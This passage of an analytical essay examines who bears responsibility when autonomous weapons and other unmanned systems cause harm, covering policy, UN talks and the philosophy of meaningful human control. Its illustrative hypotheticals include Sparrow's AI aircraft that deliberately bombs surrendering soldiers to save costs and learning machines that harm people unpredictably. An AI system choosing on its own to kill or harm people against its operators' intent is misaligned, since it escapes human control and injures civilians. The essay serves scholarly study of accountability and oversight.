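Governments have mostly assigned responsibility through written rules that attach duties to posts. The main American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. It excludes unarmed platforms and mines, according to an unofficial copy, AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in keeping with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

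These duties exist before anything goes wrong, as this view requires, but they are the same for everyone. After the strike on the family in the van, the directive would apply equally to the commander, the pilot and the sensor operator, so it would not help an investigator divide responsibility among them. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. It also criticised the change from "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, to "will".

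The directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These officials are better placed than any operator to refuse a bad design. However, one exemption covers supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden missile attack, which is roughly what the Patriot does.

A revision of the directive is either overdue or very recent. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and on 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still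 cited the 2023 version.

The accountability clause in the June memorandum makes commanders and heads of agencies answerable for keeping AI within limits on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but it does not cover who is accountable for a strike. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

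That omission will matter more if people make fewer decisions during missions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026. Humans currently initiate actions, but the doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, though its approval alone does not make them law.

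The Pentagon has been more specific about programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective 8 September 2026, that keeps developers and their teams fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. The contract programmer could not blame a coding assistant under this rule. But because the rule holds the team accountable as well as the developer, it would not by itself show which of the people sharing a login had changed the threshold.

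Writing such things down does not ensure that anyone follows them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage, so the proportions may not be typical.

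Under the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, nobody may deploy an AI system without clear lines of responsibility, and the person due to take on that responsibility should not accept it unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved. The American directive lacks such a provision. The ministry must also define responsibility for each element of a system from development to retirement, and some of it may fall on outside suppliers. In 2024 the ministry turned these principles into more detailed requirements in a directive, JSP 936. The policy allows a person to refuse responsibility, while the last screen of the responsibility advisor serves mainly to start the mission.

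Legislators can also use advance assignment to take responsibility away from the person nearest the controls. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. To have a car authorised as self-driving, a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy and take over when the car properly signals them to. A licensed operator must oversee journeys without a user-in-charge. The government aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

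The drivers are immune from prosecution, but they may still feel responsible. Someone whose car kills a child while driving itself may well feel terrible. The Act at least gives drivers a clear account of what they were and weren't answerable for, which the remote pilot who lay awake over the dead labourer never had.

Maritime regulators have kept responsibility with the ship's master but would allow the master to work ashore. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, set May 2026 as its target for adopting a voluntary code for autonomous ships and planned for a mandatory code to take effect in 2032. Delegates preparing the code agreed that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master must have the means to intervene, and only one master may be responsible for a ship at any given time. An investigator could therefore always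 trace responsibility to one person, although a master who watched a collision from an office in another country might reasonably doubt that he could have prevented it.

### Where the UN talks stand

States have agreed that humans are responsible for autonomous weapons, but have not agreed on which humans. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. In 2019 its members adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines, and states should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

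A group of government experts then worked on a draft. In the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group found it harder to agree on what humans must do. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) recounts a debate that September over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. The experts did reach consensus on a set of elements before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. But according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the final report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.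 If other states read those references the same way, they can endorse the wording without changing how they assign responsibility.

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but they did not succeed, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and reminded states that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 of them had called for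 negotiations.

Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons, but no treaty written for them settles whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer is responsible when one attacks the wrong people.

### What a signature is worth

Operators who see the same obligations before every mission will soon click through them, just as they would dismiss a warning that appears too often. The responsibility advisor can record when an operator completed their training and accepted each obligation, but not whether they understood any of it, because it does not test them.

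Designers could fix part of this with fairly little work, because the prototype already lets operators rehearse a mission in simulation. It could also show them a few scenes from that mission, ask whether the robot would fire in each, and withhold authorisation from anyone who guessed badly. This would test whether operators can predict what the robot will do, which matters more than whether they can recognise its rules.

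The two Patriot accidents suggest that such a check could prevent some accidents but not others. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case needed to know that a launcher in automatic mode would fire as soon as it was ready. This was a simple fact that other people knew, and a question about it shortly before his shift might have saved Lieutenant White. A similar check would not have saved the Tornado, because the display misled the Patriot crew, and the lieutenant who pressed the button could have fully understood and accepted every obligation and still fired.

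The more serious danger of this view is that an operator who types his name may be taken to have agreed to answer for the result. A signature can give someone a duty or make them liable to pay compensation, because people can consent to these, but it cannot make them blameworthy for something they had no way to foresee. This problem will arise often with autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person operating one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

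Defenders of advance assignment can reasonably reply that a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will hit is still aware of that uncertainty. If testers have told him that it mistakes a tractor for a tank once in every fifty encounters, and he sends it into farmland, he can be blamed for taking that risk even though he could not have foreseen which farmer would die. On this account, he should accept responsibility for deciding to use the weapon there, given what he knew about its failures. Arkin and colleagues come close to this at one point, where the operator accepts responsibility for his role in committing the system to the battlefield. But on the final screen he accepts final responsibility for the mission, which is much broader.

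The reply works only if someone can tell the commander how likely the system is to fail. At the hearing that Military Times covered, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, said that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI systems can produce very different outputs. A failure rate measured on one kind of farmland may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another. A typed name alone also does not show that the commander has control. At the same hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point about systems that recommend targets: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

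The manufacturer and the general staff will usually have more say over the form's wording than the lieutenant, and both benefit if he is the one who signs it. He could then become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. Under the British policy, people who are about to accept responsibility should refuse it if they lack control, which gives him some protection. But a lieutenant might not refuse when the aircraft is fuelled and a colonel is waiting.

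## The view that responsibility must follow control and understanding

If the lieutenant signs after all, the army has a name on file, but he doesn't understand or control the weapon any better than before. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a legal duty to take responsibility, however strict, does not by itself give anyone control. They call the control that is needed *meaningful human control*, a phrase that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats took up the phrase without agreeing what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition designers could use, so they proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing.

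Blaming the lieutenant for something he could not foresee would be unfair even if he had signed for it, and a court might not uphold it. Some kinds of legal liability require little more than a causal connection, but criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Naming someone as responsible also does nothing to prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people in the chain who are able and motivated to stop an accident, which matters more to potential victims than having someone to blame afterwards.

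Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with the defenders of advance assignment. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures secure enough control, because commanders who follow them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who ignore them are plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply with a list, drawn up by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, of what a general would have to judge before launching such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether the staff could shut it down at once. A general may be unable to make these judgments even if a procedure requires them.

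They also disagree with critics such as Asaro, who hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A planner who set the weapon's limits the day before may have much better control of it than an operator who only presses a button when a light comes on.

### Where the account comes from

The two conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They asked what sort of control people need over their ordinary actions to be responsible for them, and they called their answer "guidance control". A person has guidance control when the mental process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

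A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. His mechanism does not respond to reasons in this sense, because his phobia stops him from acting on a reason he accepts.

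People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and having good evidence for both beliefs. If someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin, he has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. The reasons a brainwashed person responds to are someone else's, even though he may respond to them perfectly well.

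Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person can be responsible for a choice that has prior causes. If responsibility required an uncaused power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine would remove it. On their theory, a machine can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts, as long as the whole arrangement responds to reasons and someone owns it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt responsiveness into a tracking condition and ownership into a tracing condition.

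### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition says that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances." This applies however much software separates the people from the effects. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is how the system would respond if the circumstances were different. For example, it would have to register children at the target if there were any, and register none if there were not. It must also act on the difference as the relevant people's reasons require.

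Good results do not prove that a system passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well. Researchers then found that it was detecting snow in the background. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these requirements:

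- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, for instance with blame, because of those effects and the person's role.

The term "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to the moment he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choice to the choices of many people. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft's automation will let him do what he may have to do. If he doesn't, responsibility for a later crash may trace back to that omission, or to the designers if they made the check impossible.

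Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander might deliberately launch an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. By this account, she is guilty because she has meaningful control of the weapon.

### A munition with a new classifier

A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an army uses one to hunt truck-mounted rocket launchers. A sergeant operates it after a two-day course. Ten seconds before impact, the munition shows her an infrared picture of its target, and she then has five seconds to cancel the dive. A major decides where it may search and for how long. An engineer at the supplier updates the classifier, the software that determines whether a shape on the ground is a launcher.

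Her latest update finds launchers under camouflage netting, which the previous version missed. In her tests it also mistook one in six well-drilling rigs for launchers, because the rigs are trucks with long steel frames on the back. She reports this in an appendix to the release notes. A week later the munition dives on a drilling rig and kills three men.

Tracking fails because the munition doesn't respond to the difference between a launcher and a rig, which matters to the major. He wants to destroy launchers because they threaten his troops, but he has no reason to attack a rig, so a munition that tracked his reasons would have flown past it.

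Tracing fails too, because it requires one person to have all the relevant understanding, and here the engineer, the major and the sergeant have it only between them. The engineer knows about the rigs but assumes that the army answers for where it uses its weapons. The major knows that he will answer for the strike but thinks the classifier works as it did in the trials he attended last year. The sergeant trained on the old version and has never seen a picture of a drilling rig.

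The engineer was arguably in a position to realise that people would blame her, which the definition accepts as enough. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the condition in a very similar case, where programmers know a machine's limits and commanders overestimate it. They evidently require more than the possibility of working it out.

A longer course for the sergeant would achieve little if it still used the old version of the software. The army would do better to make the supplier show the major each update's mistakes before installing it. Once he has watched the classifier mistake drilling rigs for targets, he knows what the weapon may do and that he will answer for it. If he then sends it over a district where a charity is digging wells and it kills people there, responsibility for their deaths can be traced to him.

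That change restores tracing, but the munition still cannot distinguish a rig from a launcher. To restore tracking, the engineer could retrain the classifier, or the major could keep the munition away from places where people drill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the second kind of remedy, suggesting that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane.

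### Four properties that engineers can build

Tracking and tracing define what an engineer should achieve but give little guidance on how to achieve it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses them to derive four properties that are more practical. Its examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties apply fairly easily to the munition.

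The system should operate only within an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which their automation can drive, and a moral domain also specifies where a system ought to operate. An engineer would model the setting, use past cases, interviews and workshops to learn what matters morally to the people affected, and then build in limits. For the munition, these might include a digital fence around villages and known wells. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that moral boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and much of what matters is hard to quantify. People must therefore remain free to decide that a system should not be used at all.

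People and machines should also have *compatible representations* of the task, their surroundings and each other's limits. A driver is in serious danger if they think the car is steering while its software treats them as being in charge. An engineer would decide what each side needs to know about the other, design displays and training to convey it, and test the software's assumptions about people. For example, the sergeant's screen might show "target confirmed" only because the classifier's score was high, while she thinks another source has confirmed the target. The designers might also have assumed that she would react within five seconds, when tests would show that tired operators need eight.

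### Responsibility in proportion to ability and authority

The third property is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take the rule from earlier work on human-machine systems by Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability covers a person's skill in perceiving, judging and acting, as well as the tools and time available. Authority is what the design and the organisation allow the person to do. Nobody should have authority to do something they are unable to do, or be responsible for something they have no authority over.

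Suppose the sergeant's orders make her responsible for confirming every target. She has plenty of authority, since she can cancel any dive. But her ability to confirm a target is limited, because she gets five seconds with a blurred picture in which rigs and launchers look alike. The cancel button makes her position look fairer than it is, because anyone reading the specification will see that a human had the final say.

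The army could increase her ability by showing her the target a minute earlier, adding a daylight camera and training her with pictures of rigs. Or it could reduce her responsibility, so that she answers only for cancelling when she sees something obviously wrong, such as a crowd. This is cheaper, but another person must then answer for identifying targets, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only humans can be responsible. The major could take on that responsibility if he knew about the rigs, as he already has the authority to change the search area.

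An operator's ability can also decline after engineers have finished designing the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that drivers who rarely have to drive lose skill and awareness. Similarly, a sergeant who was competent to operate an unmanned system in March may not be by September, so designers would have to check operators' ability again once the system is in use.

The rule is useful because it requires the organisation to state what each person is responsible for and what they could do about it. A lieutenant who wants to refuse to sign could point to a mismatch between the two. The rule is less exact than it looks, though, because ability and responsibility have no common unit. Researchers have begun to calculate how much a person contributes to an outcome, but that is only part of what the rule compares.

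### Links from the machine's actions to aware people

The fourth property is an explicit link between what the machine does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. It runs in two directions. The *forward link* means that anyone making a decision with moral implications knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. The *backward link* means that others can readily trace any consequence back to the human decisions that led to it.

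For the forward link, the supplier's release form could include a space for the engineer to list the harmless objects that the new version mistakes for launchers, and require her to tell a named officer about them. When the major draws a search area with a well in it, the planning software could show him a picture of a rig that the classifier misidentified. For the backward link, the system could store the software version, the search area and the names of the people who approved them.

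The forward link might have saved the three men, whereas the backward link would only have helped the inquiry. An organisation that spends its whole budget on logging therefore gets only the backward link, which is the less valuable of the two.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may ask for more than the original tracing condition, because it requires awareness from everyone whose decisions have moral implications rather than from at least one person. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. They also say that how much of each is enough depends on the case, so an engineer can use the properties to improve a design but not to certify it.

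### Can anyone measure it?

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise treats tracking as a matter of degree, so it would be useful to know how much a given design provides. Earlier researchers studied past crashes or interviewed drivers, and one team combined questionnaires with records of play in a firefighting game with robots. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure tracking while drivers shared the steering with a machine.

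The 24 participants, recruited from students and researchers in Delft, used a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. They drove about 1.4 kilometres of country road at a fixed speed, overtaking slower vehicles with traffic coming the other way. In every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him, and the driver had to steer away.

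The experiment compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously. In *traded control*, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough to take over completely, and resumes after the driver lets go. Each participant drove four times in each mode and, after each drive, rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood them and they understood it, whether they had worked together, and whether they felt responsible. George and colleagues based these questions on three of the four properties, leaving out the moral domain because it was the same in both modes.

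With shared control, drivers reacted faster, intervened more often, used less force and kept a safer margin from the motorcyclist. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they rated the drive, and confirmed one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood. In another statistically significant link, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they had predicted. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed real links, so it doesn't show that the other 13 are absent.

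The one confirmed link casts doubt on measuring control by asking people about it. The car followed a path recorded in advance, so it did not understand the drivers, but well-tuned steering was apparently enough to make them feel understood. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not show that a person is in control.

Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes. They had been instructed to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, and George and colleagues suggest that this was enough to make them accept responsibility, even where the system's limitations may have made it harder to exercise. If so, the defenders of advance assignment are right that telling people they are responsible can make them feel responsible. But that feeling is then weak evidence that they have the control that would make it fair to blame them.

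The study measured drivers' awareness of their responsibility but not whether others could trace it. For the munition, an inspector could start more simply than with a simulator, by asking the engineer, the major and the sergeant separately what the weapon is likely to get wrong and what each of them would be responsible for. If none of them could answer both questions correctly, responsibility would be untraceable even before the first launch.

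### Whose reasons, and control for what?

The tracking condition refers to the "relevant" moral reasons without saying whose they are. The major wants to destroy a launcher before it fires on his troops. A lawyer wants more certainty that the target is a launcher, and the farmers nearby don't want their road bombed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about the right norms will also disagree about whether a system is under control.

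Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, counts such conflicts among the main challenges for tracking, but his own objection is that even all the reasons together may not favour one action over every other. If a real launcher is parked beside a clinic that is probably empty, careful people could weigh the lives of the troops against those of possible patients and find no single best answer. It is then unclear what the munition would have to do to track their reasons. Kozlovski thinks this is also a problem for tracing. In this example, the major could defend an attack as reasonable, but could not explain why the munition attacked when holding off was just as reasonable. The explanation might be a default setting that a programmer chose without much thought.

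*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply. It discusses software agents that carry out long tasks on their own, such as an AI secretary. Nobody can check each of the secretary's actions without losing the benefit of having one. Baum and colleagues therefore propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which the secretary's employer should set out beforehand what it is for, what it may not do, what it should take into account and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what it did and revises these instructions. They say the reasons that count are those attached to her role, such as a teacher's duty to her students.

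Applied to the munition, this would give weight to the major's duties as an officer but not to his private wish for revenge. It would also let him require the munition to return the decision to a person whenever a launcher is near a clinic. That person may find no best answer either, but will at least have made the choice. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that roles do not remove every conflict. An officer has a duty both to protect his troops and to spare civilians, and these duties conflict when the launcher is beside the clinic.

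Regular inspection can reveal patterns that no single decision shows. In Baum and colleagues' example, the secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students. Similarly, each strike in a series might be defensible, yet most might hit one road that farmers use. The employer can apologise to her students and change the instructions, but the major would find the pattern only after people had died. Baum and colleagues say that people should postpone using a high-risk system if they cannot make it open to this kind of oversight.

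The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for, although different purposes call for different institutions. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the purpose is to avoid situations in which no one is responsible. Baum and colleagues put more weight on keeping risk acceptable. The two aims can conflict. If the sergeant's cancellations were wrong more often than right, removing her button would save lives but also remove a person who could answer for individual strikes.

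Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want both to avoid unreasonable risks and to preserve responsibility, but they do not say which should take priority when the two conflict. This is a weakness in a general theory of control. It matters less for Sparrow's standard, which is about responsibility, as long as nobody assumes that a system meeting the standard is safe.

### Is one person enough?

Suppose the supplier tells its engineer that she will answer for the classifier's mistakes. She now understands both the weapon's flaw and her own position, so the munition passes the tracing test as written. Yet the major and the sergeant still know nothing about the rigs, and the engineer has no control over where the weapon flies. Because the test requires understanding but not power, a cynical company could satisfy it by employing one well-informed person to take the blame.

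Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven plainly do not intend this, since they want people all along the chain to be capable of their tasks and aware of their responsibility. Kozlovski reads the condition as also requiring that the responsible person be able to act on that responsibility in practice. The proportionality rule would also rule out the company's trick, because the engineer's responsibility would far exceed her authority. But these requirements are additions to the definition, and a regulator who copied only "at least one person" into a rule would leave them out.

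Asking for awareness from everyone whose decisions matter avoids this problem but is much harder to achieve. A munition may contain the work of hundreds of people, and many of them could not say which of their choices had moral implications. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the problem of many hands remains, and that it gets worse when many devices interact. They call for changes to organisations as well as machines.

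Baum and colleagues assign each role its own duty. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, the organisation that deploys it must appoint a competent overseer, and the person who delegates the task must set and revise its instructions. None of them can fulfil another's duty. If the drilling rig case involved a failure at each stage, the supplier, the army and the major would each be responsible for their own failure, and the others' failures would not excuse it.

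On this account, they would owe *answerability*, an obligation to explain and justify what they did. It does not depend on fault and is not the same as blame. The major chose the search area and had the chance to take precautions, so he would owe the drillers' families an explanation even if he had asked about the classifier's mistakes and the supplier had misled him. An explanation is less than the discipline or prosecution that Sparrow wanted to make possible, but an army could fairly demand it of an officer who had done nothing wrong.

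## The view that design cannot settle who is responsible

Better interfaces, advance assignments and tests of control all assume that some person is responsible for what an unmanned system does. If so, designers can help others find that person and help that person do the job properly. Several philosophers and social scientists doubt this. Some argue that when a sufficiently independent machine kills, nobody is responsible. Others point out that people tend to blame whoever was nearest, whatever the designers intended. Still others think it is a mistake to look for one individual at all.

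### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the usual view that responsibility requires control and knowledge. An ordinary machine has a manual that specifies how it behaves. This gives the operator the required knowledge and control, and the operator accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

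No manual can describe what a machine will learn after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. He also imagines a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. The manufacturers did not program either behaviour, and neither they nor the owners could have predicted it.

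Matthias expected more cases like these for technical reasons. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional program, but an artificial neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights, and engineers can only infer what it has learned by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to learn. If it also keeps learning in use, test results are out of date as soon as it changes. Matthias did not think society could do without such machines, so he thought society would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

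Much of this argument depends on what a person has to control to be responsible. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. Similarly, someone who releases a machine knowing that it will make unpredictable mistakes can be responsible for releasing it. Defenders of advance assignment say this about a commander who knows his weapon's failure rate. Matthias doesn't think statistics help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that this one will. But we still hold people responsible for firing guns into the air at weddings, even though they don't know where the bullets will land.

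An army can also decide not to let a weapon learn while in use. The loitering munition's classifier changed only when someone installed an update, so testers could examine the exact version that would fly, and the engineer's tests revealed the problem with drilling rigs. A weapon that keeps learning in the field does so because someone chose to build it that way and someone else chose to buy it.

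### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a more extreme case. An aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

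1. An army may not use a type of weapon if there is typically nobody who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Unless they were negligent, the programmers are not responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible for it either, because the officer's orders do not determine what the weapon does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
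5. An army may therefore not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise partly on the need to enforce the rules of war, as he would again in 2008, and partly on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person did it. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that make such cases normal, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

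Programmers can escape responsibility by telling the buyer about the weapon's limitations, because the buyer then takes on the risk. They also cannot control a weapon that learns from experience and makes its own choices, any more than parents control children who have left home. Armies generally hold that an officer who sends out a weapon accepts the risk that it goes astray, as with an artillery shell. Sparrow agrees about the weapons that existed in 2007, but argues that if a weapon really chose its own targets, the officer would be punished for a choice he did not make.

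The fourth premise depends on what counts as punishment. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the guilty party suffer, and that we must be able to feel that punishing an innocent party is a serious wrong. Switching off a computer does not meet these conditions. If a machine could suffer in the required way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

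He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight don't fully control them, but children are too young to answer for what they do.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They grant that a child may kill without anyone being fully responsible, if the parents could not have foreseen it. But they argue that it is negligent to give a weapon to a person or machine that lacks the competence to use it properly. They therefore reject the third premise.

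This works well if the commander had reason to think that the machine was incompetent. Suppose instead that it had behaved lawfully in ten thousand engagements before it bombed the prisoners. A commander is not usually guilty of the first atrocity by a sergeant with a spotless record, but the sergeant can still be put on trial. When a machine takes the sergeant's place, there is nobody to try. *The Soldier's Share* (2023) argues, however, that ordinary moral thinking about war is already enough to identify who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon.

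Other critics deny that the weapon makes choices. If it doesn't, the programmers and the commander cannot use its choice as an excuse. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us." Noorman and Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, argue that "autonomy" is a metaphor when people apply it to robots, and that the debate takes it as given without examining how the people involved produce it. Sparrow could accept much of this, because he says he is agnostic about how autonomous any weapon is or will be. He claims only that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold people responsible for what it does.

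In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose to fill the gap with a volunteer. This person would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office, even if the agreement were their only connection to its actions. If the weapon bombed the wrong people, the volunteer could resign or apologise. Their consent would be the only difference between imprisoning them for the bombing and the injustice that Sparrow wanted to avoid.

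### Why Sparrow could still set a standard

In 2008, Sparrow asked engineers to make it clear who is responsible. This is compatible with his 2007 argument because the 2008 paper is mostly about systems with a person in the loop, who steers the machine or approves its use of force. *Killer Robots*, the 2007 paper, already said that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. As long as people make those decisions, someone is responsible, and good design can help others identify them.

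Sparrow did not expect this arrangement to last. Combat is getting faster, and in some kinds of fighting humans may soon have too little time to decide. The radio link between operator and machine is also an obvious target. Once one country fields weapons that need no operator, every other country has a strong incentive to do the same.

He also noticed that a version of the problem arises even when people still make the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer combines data from several sensors and shows each object as an icon, marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if the icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced much the same difficulty with a far simpler machine. So even when there is a human in the loop, that person may not be the one whom the 2008 standard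 should make feel responsible.

In 2007 Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to hold the commander or the designers responsible for a weapon's fully autonomous mode, but in 2008 he suggested that one or both might have to answer for it. The best way to reconcile these views is probably to allow the weapon's use only if someone could fairly answer for that mode. If engineers cannot find such a person, they should leave the mode out.

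### The moral crumple zone

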